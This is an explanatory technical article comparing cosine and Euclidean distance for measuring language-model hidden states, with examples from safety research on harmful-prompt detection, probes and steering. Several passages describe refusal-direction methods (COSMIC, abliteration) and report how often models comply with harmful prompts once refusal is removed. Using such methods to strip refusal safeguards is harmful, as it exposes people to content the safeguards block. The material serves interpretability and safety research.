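# Cosine and Euclidean distance for comparing the hidden states of language models

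## Hidden states and the two ways of measuring how far apart they are

Cosine distance and Euclidean distance both measure how much two lists of numbers differ. If each list is drawn as an arrow from a common starting point, cosine distance depends on the angle between the arrows, and Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between their tips. Researchers apply both to the hidden states of language models, which are the long lists of numbers a model computes from a text while producing its answer. Much of this work concerns safety. If harmful and harmless requests produce measurably different hidden states, a developer can look for where in the model the difference begins, or use it to detect harmful requests. The two measures often agree, but when they don't, the choice between them can change which of two prompts looks more harmful, or how deep in the model the difference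 seems to begin.

### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's chat assistants, a standard layer has two parts: an attention module, which carries information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the resulting running sum the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, it looks like this:

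h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the token's initial vector, a(k) and m(k) are the updates from the attention module and the MLP of layer k, and h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Many papers call a hidden state an "activation". The formula leaves out the normalization layers, which rescale a hidden state before the attention module or the MLP uses it. According to Elhage and colleagues, a hidden state has hundreds of coordinates in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. For example, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a detector of harmful prompts whose only input is one hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates.

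A 32-layer model produces 1,600 hidden states for a 50-token prompt, so comparing two prompts requires choosing which hidden states to compare. Many studies use those of the last token. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains that the last token is the natural candidate for a summary of the whole text, because each token's vector in these models draws only on the tokens up to that point. The same paper describes two alternatives. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. Max pooling keeps the largest value of each signal across tokens, which preserves brief signals but also outliers.

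No rule is best in every case. In that paper's tests of how well each rule picks up environmental, social and governance themes in text, the last token did best on the environmental task and max pooling on the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), max pooling did worse than the last token in every case. That comparison somewhat favored the last token, though, because it took a direction estimated from last-token hidden states and applied it to all the other tokens, where a different direction might have worked better. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) includes a more elaborate rule that scores every token, averages the scores within a sliding window of 16 tokens and keeps the highest average.

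Which token counts as "last" also matters. Chat models wrap a conversation in markers, including a short header that opens the assistant's turn. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted this header partway through a model's answer and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the header's hidden states. These probes distinguished harmful from harmless text with over 99.5% accuracy on validation data, well ahead of probes on the last token the model had generated. The paper took its hidden states after a normalization layer, which is worth checking for in any paper because normalization rescales the vectors. The final layer is a poor default. In *LLM Safety From Within* (2026), probes on middle layers detected harmful content better than probes on the last one. The paper's explanation is that the final layers turn the hidden state back toward predicting the next token.

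### Norm, direction and the two distances

Once the layer and token are fixed, each prompt has one hidden state x, which can be pictured as an arrow from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero. The arrow's length is the norm, ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²). Dividing the vector by its norm gives its direction, x/‖x‖, which has length one. Together, the norm and direction determine the hidden state. The linear representation hypothesis, a popular idea, holds that models encode concepts as directions. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) points out that the usual formulation of this hypothesis does not specify the norm's role.

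The dot product of two vectors multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results: x·y = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ. It grows when the arrows point the same way and also when they get longer. Dividing by both norms takes out the length and leaves the cosine of the angle θ between them:

cosine similarity = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖) = cos θ

cosine distance = 1 − cos θ

Euclidean distance = ‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²)

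Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones, so cosine distance ranges from 0 to 2. Euclidean distance, which many papers call L2 distance, has no upper limit. It depends on the scale of the hidden states, so a distance of 60 may be large in one model and trivial in another.

The two are close relatives. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, starts by expanding the square:

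‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y

Replacing x·y with ‖x‖ ‖y‖ cos θ turns this into the law of cosines from school geometry. Now subtract 2‖x‖ ‖y‖ and add it back. Three of the terms, ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2‖x‖ ‖y‖, make a perfect square, and the remaining two share a factor:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2 ‖x‖ ‖y‖ (1 − cos θ)

The squared Euclidean distance between two hidden states equals the squared difference of their norms, plus twice the product of their norms times their cosine distance. Most reasons for choosing one distance over the other follow from this identity.

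### When the two distances agree

If every hidden state in a comparison has the same norm r, squared Euclidean distance equals 2r² times cosine distance, so the two distances rank any set of pairs identically. Schubert uses the case r = 1 to dismiss as a myth the common claim that cosine similarity is better suited to high-dimensional data.

Even when the two measures rank pairs identically, their values aren't interchangeable. *Latent Undertow* (2026), which examines how typos disturb hidden states, reports its results as angles for this reason. When the angle between two unit vectors grows from 10° to 30°, the Euclidean distance roughly triples, while cosine similarity only falls from 0.985 to 0.866. Cosine distance grows almost ninefold, from 0.015 to 0.134, because for small angles it increases with the square of the angle. Large angles therefore weigh more heavily in an average of cosine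 distances than in an average of Euclidean distances. For example, two pairs of unit vectors at angles of 0° and 45° have a larger mean cosine distance than two pairs at 30° each (0.146 against 0.134), but a smaller mean Euclidean distance (0.38 against 0.52). Studies of harmful prompts usually average over hundreds of pairs per layer, so their curves can differ between the two measures even when all the norms are equal.

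### When they part

When vectors have unequal norms, cosine and Euclidean distance can rank them in opposite orders. For example, (3, 0) is nearer to (10, 0) than (8, 6) is by cosine distance, but farther by Euclidean distance. The vector (3, 0) has the same direction as (10, 0), so its cosine distance is 0. The vector (8, 6) has norm 10 and a dot product of 80 with (10, 0), so its cosine similarity is 80/100 and its cosine distance is 0.2. The Euclidean distance from (10, 0) is 7 for (3, 0) and √(2² + 6²), or about 6.32, for (8, 6). The identity shows that the squared distance for (3, 0) comes entirely from the difference in norms, (10 − 3)² = 49, while for (8, 6) it comes entirely from the angle, 2 × 10 × 10 × 0.2 = 40.

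Real hidden states differ in norm. According to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the norms at layer 32 of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, average 123.2 for responses in Greek and 183.8 for responses in Chinese. Two hidden states with those norms and the same direction would have a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 60.6. Two hidden states that both have norm 183.8 would need an angle of about 19° between them to be that far apart. In this model, the language of the responses would substantially affect Euclidean distances in a comparison across languages, along with whatever the researcher meant to measure.

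The second term of the identity multiplies the cosine distance by the product of the norms, so the angle has little effect on the Euclidean distance when one of the vectors is short. For example, a vector of almost zero length is about 10 away from (10, 0) whatever its direction. Even if it points the opposite way, it is closer to (10, 0) than a vector of norm 10 at an angle of 65° is. Short hidden states can therefore be near neighbors of hidden states from unrelated inputs.

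Matsui and Ferrara (2022), in *Word Embedding for Social Sciences*, correlated cosine similarity with Euclidean distance across 1.5 million random word pairs from word2vec, an older system that stores one fixed vector per word. The correlation was only −0.357 (negative because similarity falls as distance rises), but it was −0.991 after they scaled every vector to norm one. The second figure falls short of −1 because this kind of correlation measures fit to a straight line and the relation is a curve; after scaling, both measures rank the pairs identically from closest to farthest. Word2vec vectors are not hidden states, so the −0.357 shouldn't be carried over to current language models, but differences in vector length make the two measures disagree there too.

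### Rescaling, shifting and the triangle inequality

Multiplying either vector by a positive number leaves cosine distance unchanged. This is often useful in text analysis because, as Schubert notes, repeating a document's contents several times adds little information. Kulkarni (2026), in *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres*, gives an example with three invented vectors, (1, 0) for "cancer therapy", (0.8, 0.6) for "tumor treatment" and (0, 1) for "weather forecast". Multiplying the second by five leaves its cosine similarity to the first at 0.8, but its Euclidean distance from the first rises from 0.63 to 4.24. "Weather forecast", at a distance of 1.41, is then closer to "cancer therapy" than "tumor treatment" is. Kulkarni also warns that in medicine, a weak and a strong response to treatment can show the same pattern, and a measure that ignores size would treat them as equal.

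Adding the same vector c to both hidden states doesn't change the Euclidean distance between them, since (x + c) − (y + c) = x − y. It can change the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the vectors as measured from the origin, because the shift moves both vectors relative to the origin. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle. Adding (10, 10) to each reduces the angle to about 5° but leaves the Euclidean distance at 1.41. *COSMIC* (2025), which presents a method for finding the direction behind a model's refusals, defends cosine similarity partly on the ground that it needs no "origin-dependent frame". This is wrong for raw hidden states and true only when the vectors being compared are themselves differences between hidden states, so that any shared shift has already cancelled.

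Choosing either measure therefore means making an assumption about the model. According to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), anyone who uses Euclidean distance assumes that differences in magnitude are meaningful and that all axes count equally, while anyone who uses cosine similarity assumes that only direction matters.

Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance is not a metric in the mathematical sense, though this matters in fewer cases than its prominence in textbooks suggests. A metric must satisfy the triangle inequality, among other conditions, which means that going from x to y through z is never shorter than going directly. For three directions at 0°, 45° and 90°, the cosine distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle add up to only 0.59. On unit vectors, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, and squared distances can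 violate the triangle inequality even on a number line. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) proves that the violations persist however small the angles are.

The angle θ satisfies the triangle inequality and ranks pairs exactly as cosine distance does. It is a metric on directions rather than vectors, because the angle between x and 2x is zero. The proof in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) therefore treats all positive multiples of a vector as one point.

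The failure matters when software uses the triangle inequality to skip comparisons. Suppose a query is 10 away from some landmark and every item in a group is within 3 of that landmark. Every item in the group must then be at least 7 away from the query, so a search for neighbors within 5 can skip the whole group. This reasoning is invalid for cosine distance, and Schubert warns that indexes that rely on it may return incomplete results. Using the angle instead fixes the problem. Ranking prompts and averaging distances layer by layer don't depend on the triangle inequality.

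### Why compare harmful and harmless prompts

If a model answers one request and refuses another, its hidden states for the two must differ at some point before the first word of its reply. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* traces the difference to a few adjacent layers in the middle of the model. Researchers usually look for such layers by comparing distances between hidden states. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) pairs normal prompts with other normal prompts and with malicious ones, takes the last token's hidden state at every layer, and averages the cosine similarity for each type of pair. The model has begun to treat malicious prompts differently by the layer where the two averages separate. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends this method to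 models that reason before they answer, using 500 pairs of each type and comparing hidden states both at the start of the reasoning and at the final answer.

Measuring a distance requires no training, so it is a useful first check that takes little compute, and it can lead to more practical methods. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts the average hidden state of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. The direction of the resulting vector shows how the two averages differ, and its norm is the Euclidean distance between them. Probes trained on hidden states began as laboratory diagnostics and are now used as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that they often detect problems earlier and with less compute than classifiers that read the text.

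Researchers who study harmful prompts tend to prefer comparing hidden states by angle. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) gives the standard argument that direction carries what a prompt is about, the norm carries how strongly, and Euclidean distance mixes the two. This is a plausible empirical claim, but it fails in at least one related task. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) uses the movement of hidden states to predict whether a model's answer is correct. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine similarity made the predictions much worse, in some cases worse than chance. On models without that kind of reasoning training, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cosine similarity sometimes did as well or better.

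## Does the model itself use the norm?

The main argument for comparing hidden states by angle is that most language models rescale each hidden state before an attention module or an MLP (the two sublayers of a layer) uses it. Hidden states with the same direction but different norms therefore give the sublayer the same input, so a distance that depends on the norm would measure something the model can't use. This argument holds for a single sublayer in most models, but it is weaker for the model as a whole, because the norm affects how much later layers can change a hidden state.

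### How normalization layers remove the norm

The usual normalization layer in recent models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. For a hidden state x with d coordinates:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, g is a list of learned numbers called gains, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Leaving ε aside, RMS(x) is ‖x‖/√d, so x/RMS(x) is x rescaled to norm √d. Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies RMS(x) by c, so x/RMS(x) stays the same. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the gains apply.

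The constant ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but the error matters only for very short vectors. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, ran a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that Llama-3-8B had the lowest average norm, 12.12. For a vector of that norm with 4,096 coordinates, an ε of 0.00001 changes the output by about 0.01%.

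LayerNorm, from Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, also subtracts an average:

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + b

In this formula, μ is the average of the coordinates of x, σ is their standard deviation, and b is a learned bias. Multiplying x by c also multiplies μ and σ by c, so c cancels again. Ba and colleagues point out that batch normalization, an earlier method that pools statistics over many inputs, does not cancel the scaling of an individual input.

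Most models also normalize the last hidden state before turning it into probabilities for the next token, so a larger norm doesn't by itself make the model more confident.

### The raw angle is not quite what the sublayer receives

Cosine distance ignores the norm, as the sublayer does, but normalization also changes the angles between hidden states. Gupta and colleagues describe LayerNorm as removing the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), then rescaling the rest to norm √d. In principle, removing that part can turn a small angle into a large one. The vectors (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) are only 8.5° apart, but subtracting the average of 11 from each component leaves (−1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

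Subtracting the average of a hidden state's entries usually changes it very little. In six of the seven models, hidden states were almost perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), at average angles between 88.7° and 90.0°. In GPT-2 XL the average angle was 101.5°, so the subtraction turns a typical hidden state by about 11°.

The gains matter more than the division by the norm because they multiply each coordinate by a different number, which can change the angles between vectors. Dividing by the norm scales all coordinates equally. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the outputs of LayerNorm always lie on an ellipsoid, formed by stretching the sphere of radius √d by the gains and shifting it by the bias. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but gains of 3 and 1 turn them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37° apart.

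Gupta and colleagues measured the angle between each hidden state and its own normalized version. The averages ran from 11° for the normalization before attention in Pythia-6.9B to 53° for the one before the MLP in GPT-Neo 1.3B. In Llama-3-8B they were 20° and 25°, and the gains must account for all of that, because RMSNorm without gains doesn't turn a vector. These figures don't show how much the angle between two different hidden states changes. That angle would stay the same if every vector turned in the same way, but the gains turn some vectors more than others, so it probably changes somewhat.

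For RMSNorm, the corrected cosine is cos(g ⊙ x, g ⊙ y), where g is the vector of gains. For LayerNorm, it is the cosine between the two hidden states after both have gone through the whole normalization layer. Each layer has two corrected cosines, because the attention module and the MLP have separate gains. In Pythia-1.4B, the first normalization turns hidden states by 12° on average and the second by 22°. The corrected cosine still compares only the sublayer's inputs. The sublayer then multiplies them by weight matrices, which can amplify a small difference or cancel a large one.

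### The norm as resistance to later updates

The sublayer computes its update from the normalized vector, but the model adds that update to the original, unnormalized vector. Suppose two hidden states point the same way and have norms of 20 and 100. If the other tokens in the prompt are the same, the sublayer produces the same update for both. An update of norm 5 at a right angle to them turns the shorter one by 14° (the angle whose tangent is 5/20) and the longer one by 3° (tangent 5/100), so the two states, which had a cosine distance of zero before the update, are 11° apart after it.

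So a cosine distance of zero at one layer doesn't mean that the model will treat the two hidden states alike in later layers. Euclidean distance registers the difference before the update, but is a poor guide to how much it matters. The distance is 80 both before and after the update. Two hidden states in the same direction with norms of 1,000 and 1,080 are also 80 apart, but the same update would separate their directions by only 0.02°. The effect of the difference depends on how long each hidden state is compared with the updates still to come.

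The general rule takes one line of algebra. Write f(x) for the update that a sublayer computes from x. Since normalization removes the factor c, f(cx) = f(x), and the new hidden state is

cx + f(cx) = c (x + f(x)/c)

Making a hidden state c times longer therefore has the same effect on its direction as making the update c times smaller. The next sublayer's normalization removes the overall factor of c, so the same is true of every later update. A hidden state made extremely long would keep almost the same direction to the end of the model, while the updates would almost completely overwrite one made extremely short.

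Norms tend to grow with depth, because each layer adds to the running sum. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) reports norms of about 58 at layer 9 and 407 at layer 27 in Qwen3-8B. An update of norm 20 perpendicular to the hidden state would turn it by 19° at layer 9 and by 3° at layer 27. Late layers may still turn the hidden state considerably, because their updates can be larger. To raise the norm from 58 to 407 in 18 layers, the updates must have an average norm of about 19, or more if they don't all point along the hidden state. When Naihin and Stambler swapped norms between tokens, the model's output changed, but far less than when they swapped directions.

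### Models that normalize somewhere else

All of this assumes that the model normalizes the input to each sublayer and leaves the output alone. Google's first Gemma models do this, according to their technical report, *Gemma* (2024). Their successors normalize both the input and the output, as *Gemma 2* (2024) explains, to make training more stable. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) writes out the attention step, which in simplified form is:

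y = x + RMSNorm(attention(RMSNorm(x)))

The inner RMSNorm removes the norm of x from the attention module's input, as before. The outer one sets the size of the update. Before the gains are applied, every update has norm √d, which is 48 in Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304). If the gains were all 1, an update perpendicular to the hidden state would rotate a state of norm 100 by 26° and one of norm 400 by 7°.

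In the first Gemma, a sublayer could make up for a long hidden state by producing a longer update. In Gemma 2 it can do this only slightly, because the gains are the same for every token. The norm of a hidden state should therefore be a better guide to how far the next update can turn it. The outer normalization also bounds how much each sublayer can lengthen a hidden state, so the norm can grow at most linearly with depth. Gemma 2 stores each gain as its difference from 1, so the correction cos(g ⊙ x, g ⊙ y) requires adding 1 to each stored value first.

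OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI, normalize only the outputs of their sublayers, as *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) notes. Each sublayer receives the raw hidden state, including its norm. Normalizing the output doesn't generally remove the norm's effect, because an MLP is nonlinear and doubling its input can change the direction of its output. The architectural argument for cosine distance therefore fails for these models. *Peri-LN* (2025) groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 because both normalize their outputs, which is reasonable in a paper about training stability but misleading for someone choosing a distance.

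The original transformer normalizes the sum after adding each update to the hidden state. Its hidden states therefore leave each layer with nearly equal norms, apart from the effect of the gains and biases, so cosine and Euclidean distance rank pairs of states in nearly the same order.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers often justify cosine similarity on the grounds that models encode concepts as directions. Whether this favors cosine depends on whether they want to know what the hidden state contains or what the next sublayer receives. Suppose a hidden state is 3v₁ + 4v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that stand for two concepts. Its norm is 5, so after normalization the next sublayer receives the concepts with coefficients 0.6 and 0.8 (leaving aside the factor of √d and the gains). If the first concept's coefficient in the hidden state grows from 3 to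 12, the norm rises to 12.6 and the normalized coefficients become 0.95 and 0.32. The hidden state contains as much of the second concept as before, but the sublayer receives less than half as much of it.

The cosine similarity between the hidden state and v₂ falls in the same way, from 0.8 to 0.32, so cosine is the right measure of how prominent a concept is in the sublayer's input. The dot product with v₂, which is 4 in both cases, is the right measure of how much of the concept is in the hidden state. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine which measure a study of harmful prompts should report.

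### COSMIC's case for cosine

*COSMIC* gives a more specific argument for cosine similarity over Euclidean distance. The method chooses among many candidate directions for refusal. It adds each candidate to the hidden states of harmless prompts and checks whether the result resembles the hidden states of harmful prompts. It also removes the candidate from the hidden states of harmful prompts and checks whether the result resembles those of harmless ones. It then selects the candidate with the highest total cosine similarity. According to the paper, Euclidean distance would be unsuitable because it penalizes "the level of expressed behavior". A candidate that produced the right kind of change, but too much of it, would get a bad score.

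A small example shows that this is partly true. Let the harmless hidden state be (10, 0) and the harmful one (10, 5), so that refusal corresponds to adding (0, 5). A candidate that adds twice as much gives (10, 10). Its Euclidean distance from the target is 5, the same as for doing nothing. Its cosine distance is 0.05, compared with 0.11 for doing nothing. Cosine distance therefore penalizes overshooting less than Euclidean distance does, but still penalizes it. The level would have no effect on cosine distance only if the whole hidden state grew in proportion, and adding a refusal direction changes just one part of it.

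This tolerance suits COSMIC, because researchers can adjust the strength after finding the right direction. It is a drawback when measuring how strongly a prompt triggers refusal, because that measurement depends on the level.

COSMIC mistakenly claims that cosine similarity needs no "origin-dependent frame" and presents it as neutral between two theories of refusal. On the linear theory, a model that isn't inclined to refuse has no component along the refusal direction, so removing refusal means deleting that component. On the affine theory, harmless prompts already produce a baseline component, and removing refusal means returning to that baseline. The theories therefore place zero at different points. COSMIC takes the cosines of averaged raw hidden states, which puts zero at the origin, as the linear theory does.

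The zero point may matter in practice. With directions that COSMIC selected, Gemma-2-9B complied with 78% of harmful test prompts after returning to the baseline and 46% after plain deletion. For Qwen2.5-72B, deletion had the higher rate, 89% compared with 57%. In this test, a system prompt made the models refuse everything during the selection stage, but results without that prompt were within about one percentage point. The baseline may not fully explain the differences, because deletion edited every layer and the other method edited only one. Despite its dependence on the origin, COSMIC finds useful directions, generally about as good as those from a method that looks for refusal phrases in the output.

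### Sparse autoencoders that score by cosine

The most extensive experiments in favor of cosine come from Naihin and Stambler, whose paper was a spotlight at an ICML 2026 workshop on interpretability. They studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rebuild each hidden state from a few of them. Researchers use the dictionary as a list of the concepts a model represents. A standard sparse autoencoder takes the dot product of the hidden state with each entry and keeps the highest scores, here an average of 80 per token out of 65,536 entries. Because dot products grow with the norm, a long hidden state raises the scores of all the entries it matches even loosely. Naihin and Stambler replaced the dot product with this score:

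score = eᵇ ‖x‖ᵃ cos(x, w) + bias

Here w is the entry's direction, and training sets a, b and the bias. With a = 0 the norm has no effect on the score, and with a = 1 the score is a dot product again, up to a constant factor. The vector x is the hidden state minus a learned center, so the cosine is measured from that center rather than the raw origin.

At layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, the exponent a started at 0 and settled at 0.26. At that value, doubling the norm raises the first term of the score by about 20%, whereas a dot product would double it. When each entry had its own exponent, the exponents averaged 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. Naihin and Stambler read this as a sign that direction carries the useful information.

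The exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because it reflects what the autoencoder needs to rebuild hidden states at full length, which isn't the same as what the language model uses. In an early run, pure cosine scoring with no adjustable scale failed for this reason and left 97% of the dictionary unused. The average exponent at layer 27 also rose with training, from about 0.01 after 5 million tokens to 0.11 after 50 million and 0.36 after 500 million, so it may not have reached its final value.

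The tests of the dictionaries themselves are more convincing. For each of eight text classification tasks, Naihin and Stambler measured how well the best single entry could classify the text by itself. Average accuracy was 66.7% with the standard score and 81.3% with the cosine score and separate exponents, though both versions rebuilt the hidden states about equally well overall. A large share of the standard dictionary's entries responded to the norm. Among the standard entries with no counterpart in the cosine version, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

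In another test, they took a trained standard autoencoder and changed only the scoring formula. Accuracy rose from 69.4% to 76.3%, although reconstruction got worse. Of their experiments, this one is the most like a researcher's choice of distance, because the model and the dictionary stayed the same. But all these experiments compared cosine with the dot product, and Euclidean distance responds to the norm differently. A long hidden state has large dot products with many entries, but it is far from most short hidden states. The results show that large differences in norm can obscure content, but not how well Euclidean distance would have performed.

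Cosine did worse on sentiment, where the standard dictionary scored 91.5% and the cosine version with separate exponents scored 88.0%, so the norm may carry useful information there. The advantage of cosine also disappeared in the deep layers of three models with LayerNorm (two from the Pythia family and Falcon-7B). Naihin and Stambler suggest that LayerNorm's subtraction of the average lets information about the norm reach the sublayer. This can't be right as stated, because LayerNorm, including the subtraction, exactly cancels any positive rescaling. Another possible cause is that later updates have less effect on long hidden states, but this is also true of RMSNorm models, so it wouldn't explain the difference by itself.

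None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the experiments did not cover models trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The eight tasks included recognizing languages, professions and news topics, but not harmful prompts.

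## Testing whether direction or norm carries the information

Researchers have to test whether the norm carries anything they want to measure, because the architecture determines only what a sublayer receives. They can train probes on the direction and the norm separately to find out where the information is, or change the direction or the norm while the model is running to find out what the model depends on. The two methods can give different answers because a hidden state may contain information that later layers never use.

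### Three probes

The first test uses hidden states from two classes of text, such as positive and negative film reviews. The researcher trains three linear probes to tell the classes apart: one on the raw hidden state x, one on its direction x/‖x‖, and one on its norm ‖x‖. If the direction probe does as well as the raw one and the norm probe does no better than guessing, the difference between the classes lies in the direction.

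In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) compared raw, direction and norm probes on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets, of which one covered truthful answers, one toxic comments and two sentiment. Averaged over the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and direction probes were both 81.4% accurate, and the norm probes were 51.9% accurate, where guessing gives about 50%. The raw and direction probes never differed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

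This match is less impressive than it looks. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where w and b are learned, and picks a class by the sign of the result. Writing x as ‖x‖u, where u is the direction, shows that the raw probe picks the first class when

w·u > −b/‖x‖

If b is zero, the norm has no effect on the decision. Otherwise the norm moves the threshold, but only slightly if the norms are similar. Three quarters of the way through the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of the last token's norm was only 6% to 9% of the average. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also found tightly concentrated norms in seven models. Raw and direction probes would therefore agree in such models almost regardless of what information the norm carried.

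Gemma-2-9B is a better test, because the standard deviation of its norms was 53% of their average. The direction probes still matched the raw ones there, although both were less accurate than in the other models (58% to 75%).

The norm probe is more informative than comparing the other two probes, but it can miss some of the information in the norm. A linear probe on one number can only set a cutoff, so it would miss a class whose norms vary unusually widely around a typical mean. It would also miss information that the norm adds only in combination with the direction. A fourth probe, trained on the direction with the norm appended as an extra coordinate, could check for that.

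How the probes are trained can also create a false difference. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja) reports results for the same three probes, trained to recognize parts of speech in Pythia-410M, a small open model. In the main comparison, accuracy is 82.3% for the raw hidden state, 81.6% for the direction and 29.7% for the norm, where guessing gives 16.7%. The layer-by-layer results average 91.6%, 79.9% and 26.1%. Removing the norm therefore lowers accuracy by less than one point in the main comparison but by 12 points in the layer-by-layer results. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

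A probe trained on unit vectors may do worse because its inputs are small. A coordinate of a unit vector in 1,024 dimensions is typically about 0.03, so the probe needs large weights to separate such vectors, and common training methods penalize large weights. Multiplying every unit vector by the average norm before training would remove this problem without restoring information about individual norms.

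Neither study tested harmful requests. The closest case they tested was toxic comments, but a model may represent an offensive comment quite differently from a request for help with a crime. Anyone comparing harmful and harmless prompts should therefore train the probes on their own prompts, which takes little work once the hidden states are available.

### Changing the norm at a fixed angle

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the norm while their models were running. Their experiment used steering, which means altering a model's hidden states to push its output toward some concept, such as positive sentiment. They took the difference between the average hidden states of two classes and scaled it to norm one, which gave a concept direction s. At one layer, they then replaced every hidden state x with

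y = β‖x‖ (γs + √(1 − γ²) v)

Here v is a unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s. The number γ is the cosine between the new hidden state and the concept direction, so it sets the angle. The number β sets the norm, and β = 1 leaves it unchanged.

At γ = 0.7, making the norm 1.2 times larger improved perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But the improvement was from 152 times the unsteered model's perplexity to 84 times, so the model was badly damaged either way. At weaker settings, the norm made little difference:

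| γ | Angle to concept direction | Perplexity at original norm | Perplexity at 1.2 times the norm | β that preserves the other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84° | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 7.98 | 6.21 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 151.8 | 83.5 | 1.40 |

The perplexities are multiples of the unsteered model's. Changing the norm hardly affected how well the steering worked. At each γ, the average task score varied by at most 2.5 points across four values of β. The scores were lower at γ = 0.7 than at 0.5, so there is no reason to choose γ = 0.7, where the norm matters most.

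Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that strong steering at a fixed norm leaves too little room for the other content in the hidden state. This can't be the whole explanation, because β scales the concept and the other content equally, and the next normalization layer removes that scaling. But β does change the size of the hidden state relative to later updates.

If x is perpendicular to s, steering changes the length of its original content from ‖x‖ to β√(1 − γ²)‖x‖. At γ = 0.7, 71% of that length remains if β = 1 and 86% if β = 1.2. Keeping all of it would take β = 1.40. The last column of the table gives this value for each γ, and the results roughly follow it. Of the values tested (0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2), β = 1.0 was best at γ = 0.1 and β = 1.2 was best at γ = 0.5 and 0.7. So the norm probably matters here because it keeps later updates from overwhelming the original content, and it can do this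 without carrying any information about the concept.

Another of their comparisons fits this account less well. They added the same multiple of s to every hidden state, with and without restoring the original norms afterward. The two versions have the same directions but different norms, yet their perplexities stayed close even under strong steering.

### Moving the direction or the norm by the same distance

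A 10° rotation and a 10% change in norm aren't obviously changes of the same size, so comparing their effects could be misleading. Vardhan and Teja therefore gave both changes the same Euclidean length δ, which they call the displacement. Rescaling changes only the norm:

x′ = (1 ± δ/‖x‖) x

Rotation changes only the direction:

x′ = ‖x‖ (u cos θ + v sin θ), where θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖x‖²))

Here u is the direction of x, and v is a random unit vector perpendicular to u. The law of cosines gives the rotation angle. For example, a displacement of length 5 can scale a hidden state of norm 20 by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotate it by 14°.

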